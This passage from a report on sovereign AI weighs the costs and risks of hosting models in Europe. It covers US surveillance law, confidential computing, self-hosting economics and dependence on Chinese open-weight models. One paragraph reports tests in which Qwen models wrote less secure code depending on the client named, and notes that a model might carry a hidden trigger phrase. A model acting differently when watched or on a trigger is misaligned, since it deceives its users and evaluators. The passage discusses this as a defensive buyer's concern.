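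An organisation can also make the reverse mistake of hosting its own model while leaving its records with a foreign cloud provider. Philippe Latombe, who chairs a French parliamentary inquiry into digital dependence, says Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 70 per cent of the European cloud market. If the Lyon hospital already stores its records with one of them, a self-hosted model protects only what staff type into it. Agents make this harder to manage because they fetch data from many systems and pass it to others. Dario Maisto, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, says in ITPro's *The hidden cost of sovereign AI* that buyers think mostly about where data is stored and where the model runs, while products for controlling agents look "very immature".

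### The CLOUD Act

Two American laws cause most of the concern. The first, the CLOUD Act of 2018, is used in criminal investigations. Microsoft had fought a warrant for emails stored in Ireland, and the case was before the Supreme Court when the Act passed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*, Congress settled the dispute by requiring providers to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

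This is why a data centre in Frankfurt does not by itself put data beyond the reach of American courts. According to a 2025 legal opinion by the Universität zu Köln for Germany's interior ministry, those courts read "control" broadly, so that an executive who can have a document sent over controls it. A court can therefore order an American parent company to have its German subsidiary hand over data, and can impose fines or criminal penalties if the parent refuses.

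The law limits officials' access to foreign servers, though. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal explain that an investigator needs a warrant from an independent judge to obtain the content of communications. The judge must find probable cause that a specific crime occurred and that the account holds evidence of it, and the warrant must describe the data. A provider can object that the order is unlawful, too burdensome, in breach of a legal privilege or in conflict with another country's law.

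The Cologne opinion gives less reason to rely on such objections. The Act created a special right to object for data from countries with an agreement with the United States, and the EU had no such agreement when the opinion appeared. The FBI can also demand subscriber and billing records, but not content, by sending a letter that no judge reviews beforehand. For a hospital, these records could show which department used a service and when, but not what was in a patient's file.

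American courts may also have jurisdiction over a European supplier. The Cologne opinion warns that a branch in the United States, or even a service offered to American customers, can be enough. Swire and Daskal agree that jurisdiction depends on such contacts, but add that a court currently has no way to issue a warrant to a company outside the United States. Since obtaining content requires a warrant, a developer based only in Europe looks fairly safe, even with some American customers. A developer with an office in California is in a weaker position, and a buyer should ask whether staff there can retrieve customer data.

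### Section 702

Intelligence agencies use Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which does not require suspicion of a crime. The attorney general and the director of national intelligence write a certification, valid for up to a year, that sets out what kinds of foreign intelligence the agencies may collect and how. A secret court reviews the certification, and the government then sends directives to service providers. No judge reviews the individual targets, who must be non-Americans believed to be abroad. WNYC's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* puts the number of targets at hundreds of thousands a year.

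According to the Cologne opinion, the section binds American service providers of every kind, which would include an AI developer. It reaches data on any server in the United States, whoever owns the server. For a server elsewhere, this again depends on whether an American company controls it. A law firm's summary on JD Supra says that data held abroad only by non-Americans may fall outside the section, and that a provider cannot refuse a directive by invoking European data protection law.

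Congress let Section 702 expire on 12 June 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing directives stay binding until they run out, and that the secret court can hold a provider in contempt for ignoring one. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives the end date as 17 March 2027. The government wants a renewal before then, but as of 18 November Congress had not decided whether to attach one to the annual defence bill, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

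The main reform under debate would require a warrant for searching Americans' messages, which would not protect a French patient. If Congress passes no renewal, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would be a large change for a private bank's customers, but would matter less to a foreign ministry, which is by definition part of a foreign power.

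A 2022 US presidential order gives Europeans some protection by limiting American surveillance to what is necessary and proportionate and providing a court to review complaints. The EU's permission to send personal data to certified American companies depends on this order. Latombe challenged that permission, lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025 and appealed. A president can revoke the order without Congress, which matters to a ministry planning for a dispute with Washington.

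### What Microsoft told the Senate

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public purchasing asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without France's agreement. Carniaux, who was under oath, replied, "No, I cannot guarantee" it, in the translation by All About Industries. The question concerned data that Microsoft receives through UGAP, the central purchasing body that serves schools and town halls, according to heise online's *Not sovereign*. ActuIA reports that he also admitted that Microsoft provides data if it is compelled to.

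Carniaux was describing Microsoft's legal position. He did not report that the company had passed French data to the US government, although people often quote his statement as proof that it does.

The companies gave a fuller reply on 13 May 2026, when Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) testified under oath to Latombe's inquiry. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026) records that the inquiry's rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked whether they would have to hand over French data once a judge had rejected every challenge. Microsoft's Corine de Bilbao repeated that the company contests such requests and offered a written answer. Arnaud David of AWS called the case hypothetical. Google's Frédéric Geraud de Lescazes said his company obeys judges in every country where it operates. Chatelain took Microsoft's and AWS's answers as a yes. That is a fair reading, because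 no company can lawfully promise to defy a final order.

Microsoft testified that it had never disclosed data from a European public administration, and that it had one case involving a private company in the past three years. AWS said it had never given the American government data belonging to companies or governments outside the United States in response to a request. These sworn statements are good evidence that criminal warrants rarely reach a European hospital's data.

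The companies' figures are much weaker evidence about section 702. Google said that American law prevents it from giving exact numbers, so it publishes ranges such as 0 to 500. Latombe asked how the other companies could give precise totals when some requests are secret. David insisted that the AWS figure covers all types of request, but nobody outside the company can check it. De Bilbao also described the CLOUD Act too generously by saying that it covers only serious crimes such as terrorism. In Swire and Daskal's account, that limit applies to foreign governments that request data from American companies, while American investigators only have to be investigating a specific crime.

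The companies' safeguards each address a different part of the problem. Contesting an order can stop it if it is unlawful and otherwise delay it. Local staffing prevents an employee in Seattle from quietly retrieving a file. In January 2026, AWS opened a separate European cloud that is run only by European staff and can keep working if Europe is cut off. But it still belongs to an American parent company, so the Cologne opinion's point about control applies despite the local staffing.

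Changing who owns the cloud operator protects data further. S3NS, the Thales company that runs Google's technology in France, gives Google an observer's seat with no vote or veto. Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini set up to run Microsoft's technology, keeps its services physically disconnected from Microsoft's public cloud. In either case, an American judge seeking the data would have to address an order to a company that neither Google nor Microsoft controls. A closed model in such a cloud protects data almost as well as self-hosting, although the buyer still depends on the American partner for updates.

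### Encryption and the moment of use

The companies' strongest technical reply is that customers can hold their own encryption keys. This works well for stored data. If the hospital encrypts its archive and keeps the key in its own building, the cloud company can hand over only scrambled text.

A model cannot summarise an encrypted record, because it splits text into tokens and computes how they relate, and encryption destroys those relations. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data exist but are far too slow for large models. The machine that runs the model therefore has to decrypt the record first, and whoever controls that machine could copy the record during the seconds it is decrypted. Even if a provider encrypts the archive and the customer holds the key, every prompt can still be exposed in this way.

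Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. It works in four steps:

1. The processor sets aside a sealed area and encrypts its memory with a key that never leaves the chip.
2. It computes a fingerprint of the software loaded there and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The hospital's system checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the version it approved and only then releases the key to the patient's record.
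4. The model reads the record inside the sealed area, and the answer leaves in encrypted form.

The cloud company's administrators can no longer read the prompt, even if ordered to. Nvidia's recent data-centre chips support the method, so it can work for large models. De Bilbao named it as one case where Microsoft would be unable to comply with a request.

The hospital then has to trust the chip's maker, usually American, and the software in the sealed area. A fingerprint proves that the software has not changed, but it doesn't rule out that the software keeps copies of the data. Checking that requires inspecting the code, which developers of closed models seldom allow. With an open-weight model and open software, the hospital or an auditor can inspect it, so in this case control of the model does improve data protection on somebody else's machines.

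Physical access is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts secret keys from the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors using a device that costs under $1,000 and attaches to a server's memory. An ordinary hacker cannot walk into a data centre, but the cloud company that would receive the order owns the building.

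A provider that makes itself unable to comply might also violate American law. According to the Cologne opinion, a provider without the keys would probably fall outside the disclosure duty. But American procedure obliges companies to preserve evidence they expect a court to need, and a provider that deliberately locks itself out of the data could face fines or criminal penalties. That risk falls on the provider rather than the hospital, but it gives the provider a reason to change the product.

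For most hospitals, confidential computing with well-checked software would make the danger from a foreign order very small, with little or no loss of model quality. A defence ministry has a better case for using its own building, because it has to consider opponents with the skill and patience for a physical attack.

### What the law demands of buyers

European rules in force in late 2026 mostly require regulated buyers to manage the risk of foreign suppliers. They require control only for certain sensitive data, and only over the cloud and its operator. None of the rules below requires a bank or hospital to hold a model's weights.

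| Rule | Whom it binds | What it demands | Type of demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms in the EU | Assessment of concentration risk, audit rights, tested exit plans | Managed risk |
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Anyone handling personal data under EU law | A legal ground, security, lawful transfers abroad | Managed risk |
| French certification for hosting health data | Companies that host health data for others | Storage in the European Economic Area, disclosure of exposure to foreign law | Location |
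| French rules based on SecNumCloud | State bodies with particularly sensitive data | A cloud protected from foreign law | Control of the cloud |
| Cloud and AI Development Act, upper levels | Public bodies, after a risk assessment | European ownership and control | Control of the cloud (proposed) |

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. Before a bank signs a contract for an important function, it must ask whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether too much already depends on it. The contract must state where the supplier processes data and give the bank rights to inspect. The bank also needs a tested exit plan that names alternatives. Banks may still depend on the largest cloud companies, including the three American ones, but European supervisors placed those companies under direct oversight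 in November 2025.

A bank could meet DORA's exit requirement with a plan to move from one American developer to another, but that plan would probably not help if the alliance with the United States broke down. Passing the supervisor's inspection is therefore a lower standard than being able to keep operating after that, and a bank has to choose the higher standard for itself.

Under the GDPR, a hospital that uses an outside model needs a legal ground for handling health data, a contract that binds the supplier and a lawful basis for any transfer abroad. A foreign court's order does not by itself justify a transfer unless an international agreement supports it. A supplier can therefore face an American order to disclose data that EU law forbids it to disclose. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, similarly requires cloud companies to take measures against unlawful foreign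 access to non-personal data.

France is stricter with companies that host health data for others. They need a certificate, and since May 2026 all of them have had to store that data in the European Economic Area and tell customers about any exposure to foreign law. An American-owned host can still qualify. A hospital that reads only the certificate may therefore believe its data is legally protected from foreign access, when the certificate guarantees only where the data is stored and that the host discloses the exposure.

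SecNumCloud, the qualification run by France's cyber security agency, does require European control of the provider. The head office must be in Europe, and non-European shareholders may hold no more than 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Geraud de Lescazes told the inquiry that Google cannot qualify "by construction" because it is American. A French law of May 2024 requires state bodies to protect their most sensitive data from unauthorised foreign access when they use a private cloud, and SecNumCloud is the established way to show that protection. S3NS qualified in December 2025 for infrastructure, platforms and containers (packaged software that runs on them), but not for finished applications. A ministry that buys an AI assistant that runs on S3NS therefore has to check the assistant separately.

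The European Commission's SEAL scale is a purchasing tool, and buyers decide which level to ask for. The Cloud and AI Development Act would make part of that choice mandatory, but it is still a proposal that the European Parliament and the member states must agree on. A buyer signing a five-year contract now should at least secure the right to move if the upper levels become mandatory.

### Freezing, auditing and keeping a model

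A ministry can satisfy every rule on data and still find that its assistant's answers change because the developer has adjusted the rented model. Lu and colleagues point out that a buyer can pay for a dedicated copy of a closed model, sometimes inside an approved government cloud, and that the model's version will not change unexpectedly. This stability lasts only as long as the developer supports that version.

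Support for a rented model rarely lasts long by the standards of public computing, and often ends within a year. By contrast, AWS told the French inquiry that a customer could still use its storage service with the same commands as in 2006. Each time the developer replaces a model, a hospital that tested the old version on past cases has to test the new one on the developer's timetable. If the hospital holds the weights, it can run both versions side by side and switch when the tests are done.

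To freeze a model, the hospital has to keep the weights, the instructions it gives the model, the settings that control randomness, the version of the software that runs the model and the documents the model searches. Staff can then investigate a harmful summary a year later by running the same record again, removing one detail, such as a drug allergy, and seeing whether the answer changes. If the hospital rented the model and the provider has since retired it, staff have only the logs. Even with the weights, an auditor usually cannot see which training data caused a mistake.

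A frozen model also goes out of date. Its answers won't cover a drug approved last month unless the retrieval software supplies the guidance, and the software around it needs security updates even when the weights stay the same. Lu and colleagues therefore advise governments to plan regular upgrades whichever option they choose. A buyer that controls the model can decide when to upgrade, but the system will become obsolete if it never does.

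A supplier that stays in business can still change its terms. The head of IT at a large organisation told the French inquiry that a new Microsoft contract cost 20 per cent more than the old one for the same services. De Bilbao attributed price rises to better products, higher costs and exchange rates, and said that prices are fixed while a contract lasts. The developer of an open-weight model can put a stricter licence on the next version, but usually cannot withdraw a permissive licence from copies already released. A careful buyer stores the licence text with the model file.

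### When the local server leaks more

AWS told the inquiry that moving to a large cloud gives organisations protection they could not achieve alone, and said it had blocked more than 300 million attempted ransomware attacks in 2025. AWS sells that protection, and the number of blocked attempts does not show how many attacks its customers would have suffered elsewhere. The argument is still a good one for small institutions, because a large cloud company has security staff on duty all night, while a district hospital may have two people who also handle routine IT support.

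Self-hosted models are also easy to expose by accident. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, does not require a password by default. It accepts connections only from the same machine until somebody changes a setting, often to let colleagues use the model. In January 2026, the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported about 175,000 Ollama machines in 130 countries that anybody on the internet could reach. Many were on home connections, so the number is not an estimate of how often hospitals expose their models, but a hospital technician can make the same mistake.

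Data can also leak to people within the organisation. If a hospital connects its model to every patient record, a porter might be able to find out a neighbour's diagnosis. The retrieval software has to check what each user may see before it passes any text to the model, because the model cannot be relied on to withhold text it has been given. The logs kept for audits also contain copies of patients' data and need the same protection.

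Whether self-hosting is safer therefore depends on which danger is larger. Suppose a hospital that rents a model faces a 0.1 per cent chance a year that a foreign order exposes its records and a 1 per cent chance that hackers do. Self-hosting removes the first risk, but if weaker security doubles the second, the total rises from about 1.1 to 2 per cent. For a foreign ministry that puts the chance of foreign collection at 10 per cent, self-hosting would cut the total from about 11 to 2 per cent. These numbers are invented, but self-hosting would still be riskier for the hospital even if the chance of a foreign order were several times larger.

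The ministry's calculation leaves out the danger of a break-in. Under a separate presidential order from 1981, American intelligence agencies may collect data abroad without any provider's help, and the Cologne opinion describes them as doing so through security holes. Other countries' agencies do the same. If a ministry moves its model home to avoid section 702, a foreign service has to break in to get the data, so the ministry gains only if its own defences make that difficult.

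## What does running a model oneself cost, and what dependence remains?

Renting a server that can run a large open-weight model cost about $390,000 a year in autumn 2026, excluding staff and regardless of how much the server was used. Most hospitals and agencies would use so little of its capacity that each answer would cost many times more than the same answer from a hosted service. The buyer would still depend on American chips and, often, on Chinese developers for the next model. But a hosted model can become unavailable in an evening, whereas the weights and chips a buyer already holds lose their value over years.

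### One server, busy and idle

GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that came within a point of Claude Opus 4.8 on legal work, has 744 billion parameters. For regular service, Pipeshift's *How to Deploy GLM-5.2 for Low-Latency Inference* recommends an 8-bit version, which fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. On 31 October 2026, the chip-rental company Spheron charged $5.52 an hour per chip, or $44.16 an hour for the server. Renting the server around the clock for a year at that rate would cost about $387,000.

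In SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on H200*, the best result for an earlier version of the model is 852 tokens a second per chip, with eight tokens of input for each token of output. At that speed, the server could process 215 billion tokens a year. The hourly price and the speed determine the cost:

cost per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 / (3,600 × tokens per second)

A million tokens cost $1.80 at full load. The rent stays the same when the load falls, so at a tenth of capacity they cost $18.

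A buyer can also pay somebody else to run the same model. In August 2026, Mistral's *Pricing* page listed GLM-5.2 at $1.40 per million input tokens and $4.40 per million output tokens, or $1.73 per million tokens for the same mix. For closed models, *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) uses June prices of $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and $12 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. If input costs a fifth as much as output, a common ratio, Sonnet 4.6 comes to $4.33 per million tokens for that mix.

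| Use of the server | Tokens a year | Own server, per million | Hosted GLM-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, day and night | 215 billion | $1.80 | $1.73 | $4.33 |
| Full, but only 40 hours a week | 51 billion | $7.56 | $1.73 | $4.33 |
| A tenth of capacity | 21 billion | $18 | $1.73 | $4.33 |
| One benefits office | 3.3 billion | $118 | $1.73 | $4.33 |

At these prices, the rented server is never cheaper than the hosted version of the same model, and it is cheaper than the closed model only when it runs above 42 per cent of capacity. The last row shows the benefits office from earlier, which drafts 1,000 letters a day. If each letter takes 8,000 tokens of case file and 1,000 tokens of draft, it costs $1.06 on the office's own server, 1.6 cents from the host and 3.9 cents with the closed model. If thirty such offices shared the server and spread the work through the night,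 the cost per letter would fall to 3.5 cents.

Low use is so expensive because a chip has to fetch the model's weights from its memory to produce a token, and one fetch can serve many requests at once. When a request arrives alone, there are no others to share the cost. Patil measured this on Nvidia's older H100 chips, where the open model Mixtral cost $15.25 per million output tokens at one request a second and $0.87 at 25 requests a second. Even one request a second is 86,400 a day, far more than the benefits office would send.

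Featherless AI's *From expensive closed-source AI factories to efficient open-source factories* lists a cheaper server, with GLM-5.2 on four dedicated AMD chips from $7,592 a month, which would cut the cost of the office's letter to 25 cents. The company also reports that a telecommunications customer cut a monthly bill from about $150,000 to $7,600. This is a seller's claim, and the customer had heavy, steady work, for which a dedicated server makes most sense. A buyer could also purchase the chips. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.2 · Performance per Dollar* puts the largest cloud companies' cost of owning an H200 at $1.22 an hour in July 2026, less than a quarter of Spheron's rent, but a hospital buying one server will not get their prices for chips or electricity.

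Smaller models need less hardware, but that hardware still takes longer to pay for itself when usage is low. According to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a consumer graphics card that handles a million tokens a day would take 24 years to pay for itself compared with cheap hosted models. At 30 million tokens a day, it would take under ten months, or several times longer if each question includes long documents.

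### What the server price leaves out

A service that must not stop needs a second server in case the first fails, which doubles the server bill. Staffing it for all 168 hours of the week takes about five people, who together cost more than the server at an assumed $100,000 each. A hospital that already has a night team can share it across systems, but may struggle to hire anyone who knows how to run large models. Maisto, the Forrester analyst, told ITPro that the technology workforce is the only part of sovereignty his firm expects to get worse over the next five years.

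A team's skill also affects how much work it gets from the same chips. Lambda, a cloud company, measured 7,270 tokens a second for GLM-5.2 on a server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5 on B200* reports the equivalent of 22,300 tokens a second for the earlier GLM-5 on the same number of chips, using the best software and settings tested. The two tests used different loads and mixes of text, so skill doesn't explain the whole threefold difference, but a new team should still plan on the lower figure. In Lambda's test, with 32 requests running at once, users would have waited an average of more than five seconds for the first word.

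A self-hosting buyer also has to replace features that came with the rented service. Mistral lists GLM-5.2 as text-only, so a benefits office that receives scanned forms needs a second model to read them. Mistral charges $4 per 1,000 pages for its own document-reading model and $30 per 1,000 web searches. The office would have to install and secure its own document reader and search tool, or send some of its data to an outside provider again. According to ITPro, approved sovereign products also tend to offer fewer models, get new features later and take longer to buy.

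Upgrading to a stronger model may require different hardware. At Spheron's H200 price, the 64 accelerators that Kimi K3 needs would cost $3.1 million a year. A hospital that budgeted for GLM-5.2 could therefore download the stronger Kimi K3 for free but be unable to afford the hardware to run it.

Sovereign hosting usually costs much less than self-hosting at low volumes. Mistral charges 75 per cent above its list price for a business service that includes control over the region where data is processed. The surcharge also covers uptime guarantees, higher usage limits and better support, so the price of sovereignty alone is below 75 per cent. If the surcharge applied to GLM-5.2, the benefits office would pay about $4,300 a year more, compared with $381,000 more for its own server. Because GLM-5.2's weights are public, the office could also keep a copy on a few hard drives and move to another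 host if Mistral raised its prices.

### Whose chips and whose base model?

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had counted 184 government-backed AI projects with national strategic aims in 67 countries by June 2026. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* reports that about 70 per cent of infrastructure and model projects disclosed a foreign partner in the April edition and 63 per cent in the August update. Four-fifths of the projects with a disclosed foreign partner involved an American company. The fall may partly reflect changes in disclosure, because a project that names no foreign partner may still have one.

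Nvidia supplies chips to 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects. AMD, the main alternative in the cost example, is also American, and both companies have their most advanced chips made in Taiwan. Switching between them can protect a buyer from a price rise, but not from American export law or a war over Taiwan. CNAS finds it hard to imagine any state computing project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near term. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) makes a similar point about the "sovereign AI" packages that Washington promotes abroad. These packages let the partner country set the rules for a system but leave chips, models and cloud technology under American control.

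Most national models also start from a foreign one. Of the 25 projects that disclosed a base model, 14 used Meta's Llama. Chinese models were rare in these projects before 2025, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) finds them in six countries. Projects in Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Alibaba's Qwen, and Kazakhstan's AlemLLM had direct help from the Chinese company 01.AI.

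Chinese weights may soon be more common than that. *Alibaba's open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot* (Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cites Hugging Face figures showing three billion Qwen downloads in six months, against 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Automated systems download the same file many times, so these figures are a poor measure of how many organisations use Qwen, though they do suggest which models engineers now try first.

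Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, sells a Chinese model. On 11 August 2026, its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* announced that the company would run other developers' open models on its own infrastructure, starting with GLM-5.2 from China's Z.ai. Mistral presented this as a wider choice for customers who want European control over where their AI runs. GLM-5.2 is also cheaper than Mistral's own Medium 3.5, a much weaker model, at $4.40 per million output tokens compared with $7.50. A French ministry can therefore buy GLM-5.2 from a French company under French law and depend on China only for newer versions.

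### What a Chinese origin does and does not imply

Z.ai cannot switch off a copy of GLM-5.2 on a hospital's server in Lyon, and if that server has no outgoing internet access, the copy cannot send prompts to China. The Chinese developers' own apps, however, send the developer everything the user types. Governments do not always distinguish between these apps and self-hosted copies. Australia's ban of February 2025 kept DeepSeek's products, apps and web services off government systems, so an agency there could not assume that it was allowed to run the weights itself.

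An organisation that runs a downloaded model also gets the model's biases, which vary between models. GLM-5.2 did well on Thomson Reuters' test of political neutrality, while Kimi K3 did badly. *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) describes two further tests, from October. Interpretic AI measured how often a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model censors answers to political questions in Chinese. Hirundo found that the security of Qwen3-Coder's code depends on which client the instructions name. Both companies publish modified versions of the models they tested, and no independent group had repeated either study by 1 November.

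Censorship in Chinese hardly matters to a hospital that summarises records in French. The second finding, if it holds, should worry a ministry more, because staff who test the model under a neutral name would miss the problem. They can instead ask for the same program on behalf of several clients, including the ministry, and compare the results with a security scanner. That would catch this pattern, but a model could also behave badly only after some rare phrase, and nobody can rule that out by reading its 744 billion weights. American models carry the same risk, so a careful buyer reviews the code and restricts what an agent can reach, whichever country the model comes from.

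The US government may also make Chinese model weights harder to use. In July 2026, after reports that it was considering restrictions, an association writing for 179 founders and member companies asked it to keep access open. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others said in a statement that defenders need capable open models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that two of the leading closed developers were lobbying for restrictions that week. If restrictions came, a European bank with a New York branch might have to replace a model that worked well.

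Beijing could cut off the supply of new versions. On 16 October, two Chinese ministries published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026), the draft could restrict exports of models with two trillion parameters or more, or with certain world-leading abilities. Kimi K3 is above that size and GLM-5.2 is well below it. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) adds that the draft covers running controlled models overseas but not using them through a Chinese company's online service. The controls could therefore affect buyers who want sovereignty, because they need to run the model themselves and are trying to avoid relying on such a service.

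Chinese developers kept releasing model weights that month. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 available for download, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that on 22 October, an account affiliated with Chinese state television said DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed the registration needed to release models openly and license them abroad. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), Catherine Thorbecke interprets Beijing as letting the outflow continue while making clear that it can stop it.

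In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) had reached a similar view in August. President Xi Jinping had praised open source in a July speech but also called for security and control, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance openness with those aims. A registration system lets officials refuse a release, much as the American pre-release review does. A buyer can count on the weights it can download today, but should treat those expected next year as likely, not guaranteed.

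### When the domestic supplier changes course

A domestic supplier can also leave its customers without a successor model. Aleph Alpha was once Germany's main hope for a frontier AI developer. 中财网's *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts the company's 2023 revenue at under €1 million and says the company has since turned from frontier models to software for integrating AI into customers' systems. Aleph Alpha still offers a model, Kolibri, but a ministry that signed up expecting a German rival to OpenAI would no longer have one.

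Ownership is changing too. Aleph Alpha signed a merger agreement with the Canadian company Cohere on 16 September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). The combined company will use Cohere's name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. Schwarz Group, the German owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, will invest €500 million and supply computing power. Regulators still have to approve the merger (Potter, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha sign transatlantic AI deal*).

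Cohere (2026) calls the result the first "transatlantic" sovereign AI solution. For a buyer who chose Aleph Alpha to avoid American developers, that may be good enough, and Cohere's larger business makes the supplier less likely to fail. A buyer who wanted a company answerable only to German and EU law has lost part of what it paid for, even though no foreign government interfered. Neither change would matter much to a customer that already had the weights and a lasting right to run them. A customer of a closed domestic service should ask for a contract that grants both if the supplier is sold or drops the model.

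### Does sovereignty only move the dependence?

CNAS argues that a government which builds its own data centre to escape American cloud companies "only shifts exposure" from one layer of American technology to another. The consulting firm BCG calls full national control of AI an illusion for most countries. One of its examples is the chip factory that Intel planned in Magdeburg, Germany, and abandoned even though the government had offered nearly €10 billion towards the cost of about €30 billion. BCG points out that even a finished factory would have needed foreign tools and suppliers. It also says that a country can own a national language model without owning the ability to keep improving it. A country that spends heavily on today's methods could also find that the next kind of AI needs something else.

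Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, takes the opposing view that if a government holds the weights, no vendor can take them back. Grogan also claims that open models have caught up with the frontier. The private tests described earlier contradict this, but the argument about holding weights doesn't depend on it. BCG and CNAS are writing about whether a country can produce and improve AI, whereas a hospital that suddenly loses its rented model needs to know what will still run the next day.

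By that measure, moving the dependence from the model to the chips can be worth a lot. Chips that the hospital already owns keep running unless their software has to contact a foreign licence server. The buyer can test this by disconnecting the system for a few weeks.

The protection against being cut off depends on where the chips are. If the hospital runs GLM-5.2 on servers rented from an American cloud company, it no longer depends on a model supplier that could cut it off, but the cloud company still could. With a domestic host, the service lasts as long as the host's chips and contracts do. This is compatible with BCG's advice that countries run critical AI work at home on foreign chips and arrange several sources of supply.

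### How long held weights and chips stay useful

Weights do not wear out, but chips fail. Suppose that 5 per cent of chips fail each year, independently of one another. The 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 needs all eight on the server:

chance that all eight still work = 0.95^(8 × years)

If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing each year, the chance that all eight still work is 66 per cent after one year and 29 per cent after three. The buyer can improve these odds by keeping spares or compressing the model further. Spheron says that a 4-bit version, which may give slightly worse answers, fits on four H200s, and the chance that at least four of the eight chips still work after five years is 98 per cent. A few spare chips can therefore extend the system's working life from a year or two to about five, although the 5 per cent rate is an assumption and a fire or a failed cooling system could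 destroy all eight chips at once.

Old chips can remain useful for that long. Nvidia introduced the A100 in 2020, and Patil was still running open models on it in June 2026. *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment* (2025) lists 16 A100s, costing $240,000, as enough to run Kimi K2, a model larger than GLM-5.2. Newer models may run less well on old chips. Nvidia's 4-bit format, for example, needs its Blackwell chips, so an older H200 server will keep running its current model but may not run a later one efficiently.

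A model the buyer holds also falls further behind the frontier. A buyer that is eight months behind when the supply of new models stops will be 32 months behind two years later. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves about every eight months. After two years, anyone could therefore train a model as capable as the buyer's with an eighth of the original computing power.

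Further training can recover some of the lost performance. Thomson Reuters took a Qwen model that was roughly level with the frontier of November 2025 and trained it until, on many tasks, it beat some models released up to seven months later. According to *Thomson*, this took three months, no more than three dozen engineers and scientists, and up to 368 B200 chips. A hospital has no such team or hardware, but a national computing centre could do the work for all of a country's hospitals if it already had the chips.

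An ageing model is a bigger problem when the work gets harder over time. A letter about housing benefit will be no harder to write in 2029, and retrieval can supply the new rules, but in cyber security the attackers improve. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that the best model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best one 18 months earlier. The rough estimates below combine these rates of change with the hardware figures, and assume that the buyer has spare chips and keeps its documents up to date.

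| Work | What ends the model's usefulness | Useful life after a complete cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, summaries, translation | Chip failures | 3 to 5 years |
| Programming and long office jobs | New software, and much better models elsewhere | 1 to 2 years |
| Defending networks | Attackers with newer models | 6 to 18 months |

A system like this would keep working through a repeat of the 19 days in June, even on a single server with a little luck. After an exclusion of nearly four years, like the one Iranian banks suffered, it would be useful only for the simplest work. A ministry that fears a break of that length needs new models and chips from outside American control, but according to CNAS, no other country offers as complete a set as the United States.

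## What have governments and regulated firms chosen, and how has it worked?

Most buyers that chose a sovereign model use it for everyday office work, or for data they are not allowed to send abroad. The best-documented case is the French civil service, where most of the staff who tried an assistant built on Mistral's models found it useful, but most also thought other AI tools served them better. Many public employees still use foreign chatbots unofficially. Whether or not they chose a sovereign model, buyers have published very few comparisons between the model they bought and the one they turned down.

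### France's second attempt

In May 2024, the French government announced that Albert, a conversational tool built by its digital directorate, DINUM, would become the standard assistant for all public staff. This never happened, according to *The roll-out of artificial intelligence in public administrations*, a report by three government inspectorates (Cunéo, Charlottin and colleagues, 2026). Ministries kept building their own general-purpose tools, such as GenIAl, MIrAI and PIAG. DINUM's incomplete list of public AI products reached 141.

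DINUM then turned to Mistral, whose proprietary models it would test until June 2026 under an agreement published by the ministère de l'Économie (2025). The models would run on dedicated machines with the SecNumCloud qualification, operated with the French cloud company Outscale. This domestic-supplier option puts the supplier and the machines under French law, but testing a proprietary model gives the state no lasting right to keep it.

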